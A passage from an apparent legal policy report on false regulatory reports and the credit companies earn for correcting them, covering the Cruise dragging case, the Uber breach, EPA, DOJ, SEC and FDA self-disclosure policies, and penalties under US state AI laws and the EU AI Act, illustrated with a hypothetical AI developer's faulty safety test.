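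A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues for any updates on the incident, especially on the woman's condition. An employee replied that there were none, meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal then filed a report, apparently unread by any lawyer, that repeated the first account and added that there was nothing new.

By then others had learned of the dragging. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials had watched the video without glitches on the afternoon of October 3, replayed it several times, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Cruise's staff confirmed that it was. On October 6 Forbes reported a local politician's account of the dragging. NHTSA noticed it in the video Cruise had sent and raised it with the company on October 13. The DMV learned of it from another government agency.

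Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report to NHTSA on November 3, a month after the crash. It did so at GM's urging and on its chief legal officer's instructions, after one of its lawyers had argued that the report didn't need to mention the dragging because a forthcoming recall notice would cover it.

### How the authorities responded

| Authority | Date | Conduct | Result | Proof of intent needed? |
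|---|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Unsafe driving after the collision, and failure to disclose the dragging | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | No |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Withholding a full account for 15 days | $112,500 penalty | No |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Omitting the dragging from two reports | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra oversight | No |
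| Justice Department | November 2024 | Providing a false record to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | Yes |

The DMV acted first and hurt Cruise most. On October 24 it suspended the permits, effective immediately, partly because the omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe, and it didn't have to decide whether anybody had lied. Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

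The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, had an even simpler case. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's honesty rule without intending to mislead, by leaving out facts the commission needs to understand an event. Cruise telephoned an analyst on October 3 without mentioning the dragging, and sent the video only on October 19. The commission also objected to a blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared" the video with regulators.

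Cruise offered to pay $75,000, but eventually agreed to $112,500 after a judge asked why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Claims Journal (2024) called this the maximum penalty. City officials wanted the commission to investigate independently, but it relied on the report that Cruise had paid for, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). SFist also reported that Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8 million, nearly four times the three financial penalties combined.

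In its *Consent Order*, NHTSA took the view that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports. Cruise had also reviewed its older crash reports and amended four of them to add details about what its software had done. It had to pay the penalty, submit a plan for improving its reports, and meet with NHTSA every 90 days.

The criminal case came last and was resolved through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but agree not to pursue it if the company keeps its promises for a set period. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, wording that comes from section 1519. The department emphasized that Cruise had failed to correct the account in its second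 report. It gave Cruise credit for conducting an extensive internal investigation, sharing some privileged documents and parting with the employees the company held responsible. The department doesn't appear to have charged any of those employees.

### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with its own investigation, in which the law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that employees had set out to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to government. Staff had planned to show the video without describing it and then answer questions, but nobody asked any because the video froze.

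The best evidence for this account is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours. Internal chat messages show that the employees briefing NHTSA decided against a shorter clip because they didn't want anyone to accuse them of hiding something. After the meeting, one of the lawyers wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions when it saw the rest.

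Other evidence is less favorable to the company. After the NHTSA meeting, staff marked the question about the car's second movement as "[Not discussed]" in their notes, so someone had noticed the omission. Employees were still telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, although senior communications staff knew by then that it hadn't. Two interviewees recalled hearing secondhand that someone at the DMV meeting was relieved that officials hadn't noticed the dragging.

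Quinn Emanuel's investigation had limits. The firm didn't interview any regulators, and some former employees declined to talk or didn't respond. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. The firm's conclusion on intent was provisional because it was still reviewing documents.

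An admission in a deferred prosecution agreement isn't strong evidence of intent either. Cruise could end the criminal case by paying $500,000 and making some promises, whereas a trial would have cost more and risked a conviction. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't identify anyone who intended to influence the investigation. The paralegal seems to have been innocent. The lawyers who reviewed the first draft knew about the dragging, but they may have thought the form was only for notifying NHTSA of a crash. Some employees later gave that explanation, but Quinn Emanuel found it hard to reconcile with the form's wording.

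This problem will be common at AI companies, where dozens of people may contribute to a system card and the person who files it may understand only part of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's knowledge. Combining employees' intentions is much harder, because generally at least one person must have meant to deceive. Cruise might therefore have done well at trial, but we can't know, because prosecutors had interviews and documents that the public has never seen.

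### Joseph Sullivan and the Uber breach

Prosecutors had much stronger evidence against Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer. After hackers stole data from Uber in 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation that continued into 2017. The agency's written questions required Uber to provide information about any unauthorized access to personal data, according to the Justice Department's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement*.

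In November 2016, ten days after testifying to the FTC about Uber's security, Sullivan learned that hackers had broken in again. They took data on about 57 million people. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that he paid the two hackers $100,000, had them sign nondisclosure agreements, and described the payment as a bug bounty, a reward companies offer to people who report security flaws. The agreements falsely stated that the hackers had not taken any data. Sullivan did not tell the FTC about the breach.

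Uber's new management discovered the breach in 2017 and reported it to the FTC, the police and the people affected, according to the law firm Willkie (2022). The company later paid $148 million to settle with the states. Federal prosecutors agreed not to charge Uber after it accepted responsibility for the concealment.

Prosecutors did charge Sullivan with violating section 1505 and with misprision of a felony, which means knowing about someone else's felony and concealing it. A jury convicted him of both in 2022. He faced up to eight years in prison, according to Baker Botts' *Ninth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Uber Security Chief Joseph Sullivan*, but the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine.

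On appeal, Sullivan argued that withholding information is a crime only if the defendant had a duty to disclose it, and that the trial judge should have told the jury so. He also argued that the jury should have considered whether his conduct had a "nexus", or link, to the FTC's investigation. In *USA v. Sullivan*, McKeown (2025) rejected both arguments for a unanimous panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and eight other western states. An amended opinion in November 2025 reached the same result.

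Other appeals courts do require a link, or nexus, under section 1505, and in March 2026 Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to resolve the dispute. The government's brief, United States (2026), opposed review but accepted that the statute requires a nexus. This could matter to an AI developer facing several federal inquiries at once. If an employee hides an incident for an unrelated reason, such as avoiding bad press, a nexus requirement makes it harder to convict them of obstructing an inquiry they weren't thinking about.

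### Error, silence and concealment

Suppose the regulator in Wexcombe's case is a federal agency. Before the engineer finds the misconfigured firewall on April 10, the company has made an error, but no crime has occurred.

From April 10, somebody at Wexcombe knows the truth, and whether silence is a crime depends mainly on what the company is already required to tell the agency. Uber had to answer the FTC because written questions were outstanding, and Cruise had to give NHTSA a description because the form required one. If the agency had asked Wexcombe nothing about the test and no federal rule required a correction, section 1001 would probably not apply.

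Section 1505 poses a greater legal risk because the agency's inquiry into the model's hacking ability is open until May 2. An executive who holds back the correction so that the agency will close the inquiry is withholding information for an improper purpose. After the Sullivan decision, a prosecutor in California could plausibly charge that executive without proving a separate duty to disclose. The case would still be unusual, since Sullivan did much more than stay silent.

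He paid the hackers, drew up false agreements and disguised the payment. Prosecutors look for acts like these because silence alone has many innocent explanations, such as confusion about who was supposed to call the regulator, and these acts make such explanations hard to believe. At Wexcombe, the equivalent might be deleting the firewall log, making the engineer sign a nondisclosure agreement, or moving the test results into a folder marked as legal advice so that nobody would hand them over.

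Cruise doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It knew about the dragging and had a duty to describe it, but it sent NHTSA a video without pointing out that part. It is hard to call this concealment from NHTSA, because a company that wanted to hide the dragging would hardly have sent the agency a video of it. But the written report was still misleading. Officials may rely on it without watching the video, and other readers may never see the video.

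The DMV had a stronger complaint than NHTSA because it received no copy of the video until October 13, and the secondhand remarks about relief were about its meeting. But the DMV is a state agency, so misleading it was probably not a federal crime. The federal charge therefore concerned NHTSA, which had been given the evidence on the first day.

An AI developer could easily end up in Cruise's position because it has so much evidence. Suppose Wexcombe answers the regulator's question about the hacking test on June 15 by sending 4,000 pages of logs, and one line on page 2,716 records the blocked connection. If the regulator asked only for the logs, Wexcombe has complied, and it probably hasn't committed a crime even if it hopes nobody will read that far.

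If the regulator asked whether anything had gone wrong with the test, sending the logs would be a poor answer. Wexcombe could argue that it disclosed the fault. That argument would be fairly good if its staff honestly expected the agency to find the line, but weak if internal messages showed that they sent everything in order to hide it, since that is close to what "trick, scheme, or device" means. If the cover letter repeats that the model failed all 20 attempts because it lacked the ability, the attachments won't protect the letter's writer, because the letter is false and the attachments prove it.

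## What credit a correction earns

Correcting a false report rarely undoes the violation, but it can change how the authorities respond. Four American agencies have published policies for companies that come forward. These policies are not statutes; in each one, the agency explains how it intends to use its existing powers.

### The EPA's nine conditions

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the most precise scheme. Its audit policy, revised in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), divides a civil penalty into two parts. One part takes back what the company gained by breaking the law, for example by delaying the purchase of a filter. The other, called the "gravity-based" part, is punishment. A company that meets nine conditions pays no gravity-based penalty. If it meets all but the first, which requires finding the violation through a systematic search, it pays a quarter of that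 penalty.

Suppose a factory gained $200,000 from a violation and the gravity-based penalty would be $1 million. If an inspector finds the violation, the factory owes $1.2 million. If the factory reports the violation itself, it owes $450,000 if it found the violation by chance, or $200,000 if it found it through its own audit.

The table applies the conditions to Wexcombe's broken hacking test, as though the policy covered system cards and publishing the zero had been a violation.

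| Condition | What the EPA requires | Wexcombe's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Systematic discovery | An audit or compliance system found the violation | Met if the engineer was rechecking old tests as a matter of routine |
| 2. Voluntary discovery | No law, permit or order required the check that found it | Depends on what Wexcombe's framework promises |
| 3. Prompt disclosure | Written notice within 21 days, or sooner if the law says so | Deadline of May 1 |
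| 4. Independence | Discovery and disclosure before the government or an outsider would probably have found the violation | Doubtful, because the regulator had an open inquiry |
| 5. Correction | A fix within 60 days in most cases, and a remedy for any harm | Deadline of June 9 |
| 6. Prevention | Steps to stop a recurrence | A connection check before every network test would do |
| 7. No repeats | No closely related violation at the site in three years, or as part of a pattern across sites in five | Met for a first offense |
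| 8. No excluded violations | No serious actual harm, imminent and substantial danger, or breach of an order or settlement | Probably met if nobody has misused the model |
| 9. Cooperation | Information for the agency, and no hiding or destroying of evidence | Wexcombe must keep the firewall log |

The 21 days begin when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. Wexcombe's 21 days would therefore start on April 10, when its engineer had that basis, even if the engineer told nobody. The deadline would fall one day before the regulator relied on the card and closed its inquiry. The EPA thinks a company that isn't sure whether it has broken the law should disclose anyway and let the agency decide.

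The fourth condition is harder for Wexcombe to meet. The EPA generally gives no credit to a facility it is already investigating, but it can make an exception for a company that didn't know about a civil investigation and came forward in good faith. Wexcombe's credit might therefore depend on whether it knew on April 11 that the regulator was looking into its model.

The EPA takes back the economic gain even from a company that does everything right, because letting companies keep it would reward late compliance and be unfair to competitors that spent the money on time. The sum is often small. *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025), a law firm's guide, reports that the EPA seeks only this gain in the vast majority of disclosures and can waive it when it is insignificant.

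The gain from a false safety report is harder to calculate, because a regulator would have to work out what Wexcombe would have done with the true result. If Wexcombe only saved two days of an engineer's time, it gained a few thousand dollars. But if the true result would have forced it to spend six weeks building safeguards before the launch, it gained six weeks of sales.

The EPA also generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the last eight conditions and acts in good faith. This protection doesn't apply if managers knowingly took part in the violation, deliberately ignored it or concealed it. It also doesn't cover guilty individuals. The Justice Department ultimately decides whether to bring charges.

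### The Justice Department's three tiers

The Justice Department's policy covers crimes, so a developer needs it only if somebody lied or hid something. Prosecutors have long rewarded confessions. White & Case (2026) cite a 2009 bribery case in which UTStarcom, a telecommunications company, received a non-prosecution agreement and a $1.5 million penalty after disclosing its own conduct. Different parts of the department had different policies until March 10, 2026, when it replaced them with one policy for all corporate crime except certain antitrust violations.

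A company can end up in one of three tiers, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' summary, *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

1. The department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily disclosed the crime, fully cooperated and fixed the problem in good time, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as earlier similar misconduct. The company must still give up its profits and compensate victims.
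2. A company that cooperated and fixed the problem but narrowly missed the first tier gets a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years. It pays a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines.
3. For any other company, prosecutors decide what to do, and they can recommend a discount of at most 50 percent.

If the guidelines gave a range of $10 million to $20 million, a company in the second tier would pay between $2.5 million and $5 million. According to the law firm Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), the Criminal Division offered a fixed 75 percent discount in these cases before March. The new range of discounts makes the outcome less predictable but gives a company more reason to keep cooperating after it has confessed.

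Many companies will not qualify for the first tier because their disclosures won't count as "voluntary". A company must come forward reasonably promptly, before an imminent threat of exposure or a government investigation. Extreme Networks, which had sold networking equipment to a Russian weapons manufacturer, reported itself because an investigative journalist was about to expose the sales. It handed over nearly 400,000 documents and shut down its Russian subsidiary. But the Justice Department decided that the company had disclosed too late for the first tier, according to National Law Review's *The DOJ's First "Near-Miss" Resolution*. In October 2026, the company agreed to pay a fine of about $488,000 and forfeit the same amount in proceeds.

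Suppose Wexcombe's head of safety knowingly sent the false zero to a federal agency in June, and the company confessed on September 7, after the outside researcher had sent it a draft of the paper. Wexcombe would be in roughly the same position as Extreme Networks.

Companies in the first tier can still pay a lot. Two foreign subsidiaries of the German engineering company Bosch exported over $70 million of sensors and software to companies linked to Huawei, allegedly violating export controls. The Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination* reports that in June 2026 Bosch became the first company to avoid prosecution by the division under the new policy. Bosch still had to give up profits and pay a $36 million civil penalty. The penalty alone was more than three times the $11.4 million in profit that Debevoise & Plimpton's *Bosch Declination Offers First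 Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026) reports.

In July, the department also declined to prosecute Campus Eye, which managed an optometry practice, and on the same day indicted its founder for alleged health care fraud and kickbacks. The company, whose private equity investors had forced the founder out in 2024, gave up $1 million and promised to keep helping the prosecution, as reported in Mondaq's *First Health Care Declination Under DOJ's New Corporate Enforcement*. Uber, too, reported its data breach only after new management arrived. A company can confess much more easily when the people deciding don't risk prison themselves. The offer may be less tempting to an AI developer whose founders still run it.

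Under the Department of Justice's policy, a disclosure doesn't count as voluntary if the company already had an obligation to make it. The 2025 version covered only obligations to disclose to the department itself. If that is still the test, a duty to tell another regulator wouldn't stop a disclosure from counting as voluntary. National Law Review describes the current condition without that limit. On this broader reading, an AI developer that had to correct a Model Report under the EU code might get less credit than one with no duty to correct anything. The EPA's policy avoids this problem by requiring only the *discovery* to be voluntary, so a company can earn credit for reporting a violation that the law required it to report.

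A disclosure made only to a regulator or a state generally doesn't qualify either. Paul Weiss writes that it can count toward cooperation or remediation, while Covington thinks one made in good faith may earn some credit as a voluntary disclosure. A developer that has told only Cal OES about a possible federal crime shouldn't rely on either reading, and would be safer telling the Justice Department too.

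The policy also covers only criminal cases. Farrell and Rybarczyk, two former prosecutors, warn in *Once You've Decided To Self-Disclose, Here's How To Do It Right* that it doesn't protect a company from the department's civil lawyers or from state attorneys general. The department is beginning to offer something similar in some civil cases. A pilot program that opened in October 2026 may let health care companies that come forward pay less than half the usual penalties for false claims, according to *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations* (Appel, 2026).

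### The SEC's Seaboard factors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its approach in a 2001 report on a case at Seaboard, a food and shipping company. The controller of a Seaboard subsidiary had falsified the subsidiary's accounts and hidden the falsification. Within a week of learning of the apparent misconduct, Seaboard's internal auditors had reviewed it and alerted management, which told the board's audit committee. The company hired outside lawyers, dismissed the controller and two employees it thought had supervised her badly, and announced that it would restate its accounts. It also gave the SEC notes and transcripts of its interviews without claiming legal privilege. The SEC took action against the controller but not the company.

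The report explains this decision with 13 sets of questions, which lawyers now call the Seaboard factors. They cover how well the company policed itself before the discovery, whether it reported the misconduct, what it did to repair the damage, and how far it cooperated. The SEC asks, for example, whether the cause was an honest mistake or deliberate fraud, how senior the people involved were, how long the misconduct lasted, and who found it.

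A company that does well on these questions may face no action, reduced charges, a lighter penalty, or just milder wording in the settlement. There is no fixed reduction or deadline. Nothing automatically disqualifies a company, but the SEC warned that some misconduct would be so harmful that no amount of cooperation could prevent a case.

A company that committed deliberate fraud can therefore earn more credit under the Seaboard factors than under the EPA's policy. In 2024 the SEC imposed no civil penalty on Cloopen, a Chinese cloud communications company whose managers had inflated its revenue, because Cloopen had reported the fraud, cooperated and improved its controls. However, a company cannot calculate its credit under the Seaboard factors in advance. If Wexcombe had given investors the false zero, its lawyers could have told the board on April 11 that correcting it would help, but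 not by how much.

### The FDA's integrity policy

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted its policy on untrue data, known as the Application Integrity Policy, in 1991, after generic drug makers had submitted false data and bribed agency staff. Under the policy, the FDA stops the scientific review of a company's pending applications when the company's conduct raises significant questions about whether its data can be trusted. The conduct doesn't have to be deliberate, because the agency's procedures also cover data made unreliable by a pattern of innocent errors. The policy doesn't reduce fines.

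To get its reviews restarted, the company must do roughly four things: cooperate with the investigation, remove the people involved from any work that matters to the FDA, commission a credible internal review with qualified outside consultants, and commit in writing to a plan to prevent a recurrence. The agency may also require new tests, or seek to withdraw a product whose approval depended on the bad data.

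This can cost a company far more than a fine. In 2009, the FDA applied the policy to a plant in India owned by Ranbaxy, a generic drug maker, and stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from that plant. The policy gives a company with several products awaiting approval a strong reason to put its records in order quickly, but a company with nothing pending has much less to lose. Under the state AI laws, regulators have no approval to withhold, so a US AI regulator couldn't copy this policy without new legislation.

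### What AveXis knew before approval

AveXis, a Novartis subsidiary, made Zolgensma, a gene therapy for young children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. Its application to the FDA included results from mouse tests that compared the strength of different versions of the product. Some of these results had been manipulated.

According to Novartis, AveXis learned of the allegation in mid-March 2019 and had preliminary findings by early May. The FDA approved Zolgensma on May 24 without knowing about either. AveXis told the agency on June 28, five weeks after the approval and about 15 weeks after learning of the allegation.

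The FDA made the matter public on August 6. It emphasized that AveXis had known about the manipulation before the approval, and said it might seek civil or criminal penalties. It also said Zolgensma should stay on the market, because the manipulated results were a small part of the application and the evidence from treated children was still sound. Peter Marks, the official in charge of gene therapies, told reporters that the agency would probably have delayed the approval if it had known.

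Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, replied that the company had wanted to finish its investigation so that it could give the FDA a full technical analysis. This has some merit, since an early report might have been wrong and might have delayed a treatment for dying infants. But the FDA was about to make a decision based partly on the data under investigation. AveXis could have told the FDA in one paragraph that it was investigating a credible allegation, and let the agency decide whether to wait.

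In March 2020, the FDA closed its inspection with the classification "voluntary action indicated", meaning inspectors found problems but the agency didn't intend to take further action. It imposed no penalty and doesn't appear to have applied its integrity policy. By then Novartis had said it was parting with the scientists involved and had promised to report any credible allegation about data in a pending application to the FDA within five business days.

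It's hard to know how much of this leniency was credit for coming forward. The FDA doesn't appear to have published an explanation, and the strong clinical evidence might have led to the same result even if a whistleblower had exposed the manipulation. The outcome still looks generous, because Novartis sold $361 million of Zolgensma in 2019 and nobody made it give up whatever it gained by getting approval earlier than it probably would have otherwise. The EPA's rule on economic gain is designed for this situation.

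AveXis would also have missed the EPA's 21-day deadline. Even if the clock had started with the preliminary findings in early May, it would have run out weeks before June 28. The Justice Department allows more time. After an employee raises a concern internally, a company can still qualify for the first tier if it reports as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days. At fifteen weeks (105 days), AveXis would have met the outer limit, but not necessarily the requirement to report as soon as it reasonably could. Both agencies advise companies not to wait for a complete investigation. An AI developer that finds a fault in a test just before a launch would do better to send a short warning first and the analysis later, though it will be tempted to make Narasimhan's argument.

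### Whether the credit is real

A published policy doesn't prove that companies that come forward do better than those that keep quiet. In *SEC Enforcement: Does Forthright Disclosure and Cooperation Really Matter?* (2012), Rebecca Files tested whether they do, using companies that restated their accounts between 1997 and 2005, a period that includes the Seaboard report. She found that the SEC was more likely to sanction companies that cooperated than those that didn't, but that the cooperative and forthright companies it sanctioned tended to pay less.

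One explanation, which Files suggests, is that cooperation helps the SEC build its case. A company that investigates itself and hands over the results has done much of the agency's work. Another possibility is that companies with the worst problems cooperate most because they expect to be caught. Files controlled for signs of how serious each restatement was, but no outside researcher can see everything that the company and the SEC knew. Either way, a lawyer would be wrong to promise a client that cooperation will keep the SEC away. Cooperation can reduce the penalty for a company that the SEC would have pursued anyway, but it can leave a company worse off if the SEC would never have noticed it.

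There is less evidence on the Justice Department's new policy. Campus Eye, in July 2026, was the second company to avoid prosecution under it, and Extreme Networks, in October, was the first to fall under its second tier. These three cases can show that the department keeps its word to some companies, but not how many others considered the terms and did not come forward.

The EPA's policy has a longer record. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used it to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In a survey of users, 88 percent said they would use it again, but the survey left out companies that had considered disclosing and decided against it.

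A regulator should care more about whether companies behave better after receiving credit. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared plants that had disclosed violations under the audit policy with similar plants that hadn't, before and after the disclosures. Regulators paid less attention to the plants that had disclosed, in effect treating disclosure as a sign that a plant was policing itself. This trust turned out to be justified, since those plants then complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance.

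This is probably the best evidence for giving credit, but it doesn't establish that the credit caused the improvement. A plant manager who had already decided to clean up might disclose old violations as part of the same effort, and matching plants on their records can't fully rule this out. The cause may not matter much to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, because a confession is a useful signal either way. It matters more if the regulator hopes a larger discount would make bad companies improve.

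Other research suggests the audit policy has limits. Short and Toffel found in 2008 that plants were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. In 2010 they found that plants were less likely to keep their promises to police themselves if they had poor compliance records or had made the promise under an explicit threat. Credit therefore seems to complement enforcement rather than replace it. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that companies typically disclosed violations, such as reporting and record-keeping failures, that were minor compared with those the EPA found itself.

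The last finding should worry an AI regulator. If the regulator counted corrections, Wexcombe could earn an excellent reputation by promptly reporting every swapped digit while saying nothing about the firewall. However, a false report may be the main violation in AI, whereas a missing record at a chemical plant matters much less than a leaking tank.

### No stated credit in the state AI laws

The three state AI laws give a developer no explicit credit for correcting a false statement. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, "in an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation". New York's penalty also depends on severity, and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the text from the New York State Senate. Neither state's penalty clause mentions correction,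 self-reporting or cooperation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois penalties as mirroring New York's. Neither that article nor McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, mentions a discount for correction.

A court could take some account of a correction when it assesses severity, because an error that misled people for a day is less severe than one that misled them for six months. If Wexcombe corrected its card on April 11, it could fairly argue that hardly anybody had relied on the zero yet. But the severity of a violation doesn't reflect the company's honesty afterwards. Suppose Wexcombe corrects the card on April 11 only because a journalist has called. The error has lasted as long as if the company had volunteered the correction, so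 a judge who looked only at severity would set the same penalty, while the Justice Department would treat the two cases very differently.

New York's and Illinois's higher maximum penalties for later violations also create a small risk for honest companies. If Wexcombe reports its first violation and pays even a token penalty, the state may treat its next mistake as a subsequent violation, which carries three times the maximum penalty. The EPA similarly counts a violation that earned a discount as a prior violation, but only for three years.

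The attorneys general decide whether to sue, and they can settle for less than the maximum penalty. A developer with a good lawyer will ask for leniency and may well get it. But the developer learns this only after it has confessed, and an incentive to confess has to be clear on the day the engineer finds the fault. The attorneys general could solve much of this problem without new legislation by publishing a policy on how they will use their discretion, as the EPA did. None of the three appears to have done so for these laws. A promise from New York's oversight office alone would give developers less assurance, because it is the attorney general who sues over false statements.

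### Safe harbors for AI developers

A safe harbor would go further than a discretionary policy by giving legal protection to anyone who met its conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a safe harbor for companies, which would reward much the same conduct as the EPA's policy does and exclude some serious or bad-faith violations.

The paper's formal recommendation is narrower and covers different people. It recommends that policymakers and developers protect auditors and safety researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Auditors usually have much less money than the companies they inspect, and might turn down the riskiest systems for fear that a developer would sue them over a critical report. Researchers might fear losing access to the model. The protection would therefore cover lawsuits and account suspensions.

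To qualify for the safe harbor, testers would have to follow disclosed rules and report their findings responsibly, without stealing or misusing sensitive information. It would not protect conduct that broke other laws, and in a dispute testers would have to show that they had met the conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract before any legislature acted. The safe harbor could indirectly help correct false reports, because an outside researcher like the one who repeated Wexcombe's hacking test would be more willing to run such a test and publish the results.

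The paper identifies a "liability gap" as the main risk of its own proposal: neither the auditor nor the developer would be responsible for a harm that the audit should have caught. It expresses stronger reservations about legal shields for developers, arguing that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people would make things worse for almost everyone. According to the paper, the case for a shield is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that the best available precautions couldn't have prevented. A developer's false statement about its own tests is almost the opposite case, because the developer is in the best position to prevent it.

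Some states have passed laws that give companies immunity for violations they disclose, or keep their environmental audits secret. The EPA opposes both. It argues that immunity stops a state from imposing a penalty that fits a serious violation, and that secrecy keeps facts from people whom the violation harmed. Its own policy avoids these problems because the agency keeps its discretion and can still collect what the company gained economically from the violation. But the policy gives companies less certainty, since a company can meet every condition in good faith and then have to argue with an official about whether it did. The choice between immunity and discretion depends partly on how much one trusts the regulator to keep an informal promise. An AI developer dealing with a new office that has never handled a case has less evidence for that trust than a factory dealing with the EPA.

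Copying the EPA's nine conditions into AI regulation would also create problems. The agency gives no credit for violations found through legally required monitoring, but the state AI laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If Wexcombe had promised in its framework to recheck every hacking test after release, the recheck that found the firewall fault would arguably be compulsory, and Wexcombe would get no credit. A rival that had made no promises in its framework would get full credit for the same discovery. This would give developers a reason to remove promises from their frameworks. Illinois's compulsory audits, which begin in 2028, raise a similar question about errors that the auditor finds. A sensible rule would give credit for errors found through checks that a developer chose to promise, but not for errors that an outsider had to point out.

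The EPA gives no credit for violations that may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. The false statements that break the state AI laws are mostly about catastrophic risk, so a broad version of this exclusion might cover nearly every error important enough to report. As of 2000, the EPA had never denied credit under this exclusion or the one for serious harm. An AI regulator could get closer to that practice by denying credit only for errors that had contributed to serious harm, or that the company had left in place after learning how dangerous they were.

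Finally, regulators have to decide when a developer has discovered an error. The EPA's deadline starts when any employee or agent has reason to believe there may be a violation, which works well for a plant where a person reads the gauges. AI developers increasingly use their own models to check test logs and draft reports. If a model flags the firewall fault on April 2 and nobody reads the message until April 10, a deadline based only on what people knew would start on April 10, and a company could gain time by leaving its alerts unread. Starting the deadline when the alert arrives would be stricter, but it could punish a developer for ignoring one true warning among thousands of false ones. A compromise would start it when a reasonably careful team would have read the alert, which for a warning about a main safety test should be within a day or two.

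## How large a penalty must be to make correction worthwhile

A discount for correcting a false report does little if the full penalty is too small to deter a company from keeping quiet. When Wexcombe's engineer finds the misconfigured firewall, the company can weigh the consequences of correcting its report against the risk of saying nothing. The fine is only one factor, and under the American AI laws it may be the smallest.

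### What the state laws can charge

The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version of SB 53 set California's maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* quotes Attorney General Kwame Raoul as saying at the Illinois signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough".

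Only the attorneys general can collect these penalties. The New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private lawsuits under them, so a customer who had relied on Wexcombe's card would have to sue under some other law.

None of the three laws explains how to count violations. Suppose the card contains three materially false statements: the zero on the hacking test, the claim that a filter screens all requests, and the claim that a test was done when nobody ran it. If a court treats the whole card as one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million in each state. But the penalty clauses apply to a developer that "makes a statement" in breach of the rule, which suggests counting each statement separately. California could then seek $3 million. New York and Illinois could each seek $7 million if the second and third statements count as "subsequent" violations, or $3 million if a violation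 is subsequent only when it follows an earlier court judgment. Wexcombe's maximum penalty across the three states could therefore be as low as $3 million or as high as $17 million.

The maximum penalty for a false claim about catastrophic risk is the same after a day as after a year, whereas the penalty for a false office address grows by $1,000 a day.

Consumer protection law could cost a developer far more. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is using against OpenAI, allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts can find many violations. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the false statements, rather than one for each statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive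 marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A court would be very unlikely to count SB 53 violations per person, because a $1 million penalty for every reader of a system card would be absurd.

### What the EU can charge

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Wexcombe's turnover were €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

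This power is new. Most of the AI Act's chapter on penalties has applied since August 2, 2025, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists Article 101 as an exception, so it took effect on the act's general starting date, August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers that day. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so the Commission may have to wait until then to fine anyone for a poor risk assessment of an older model.

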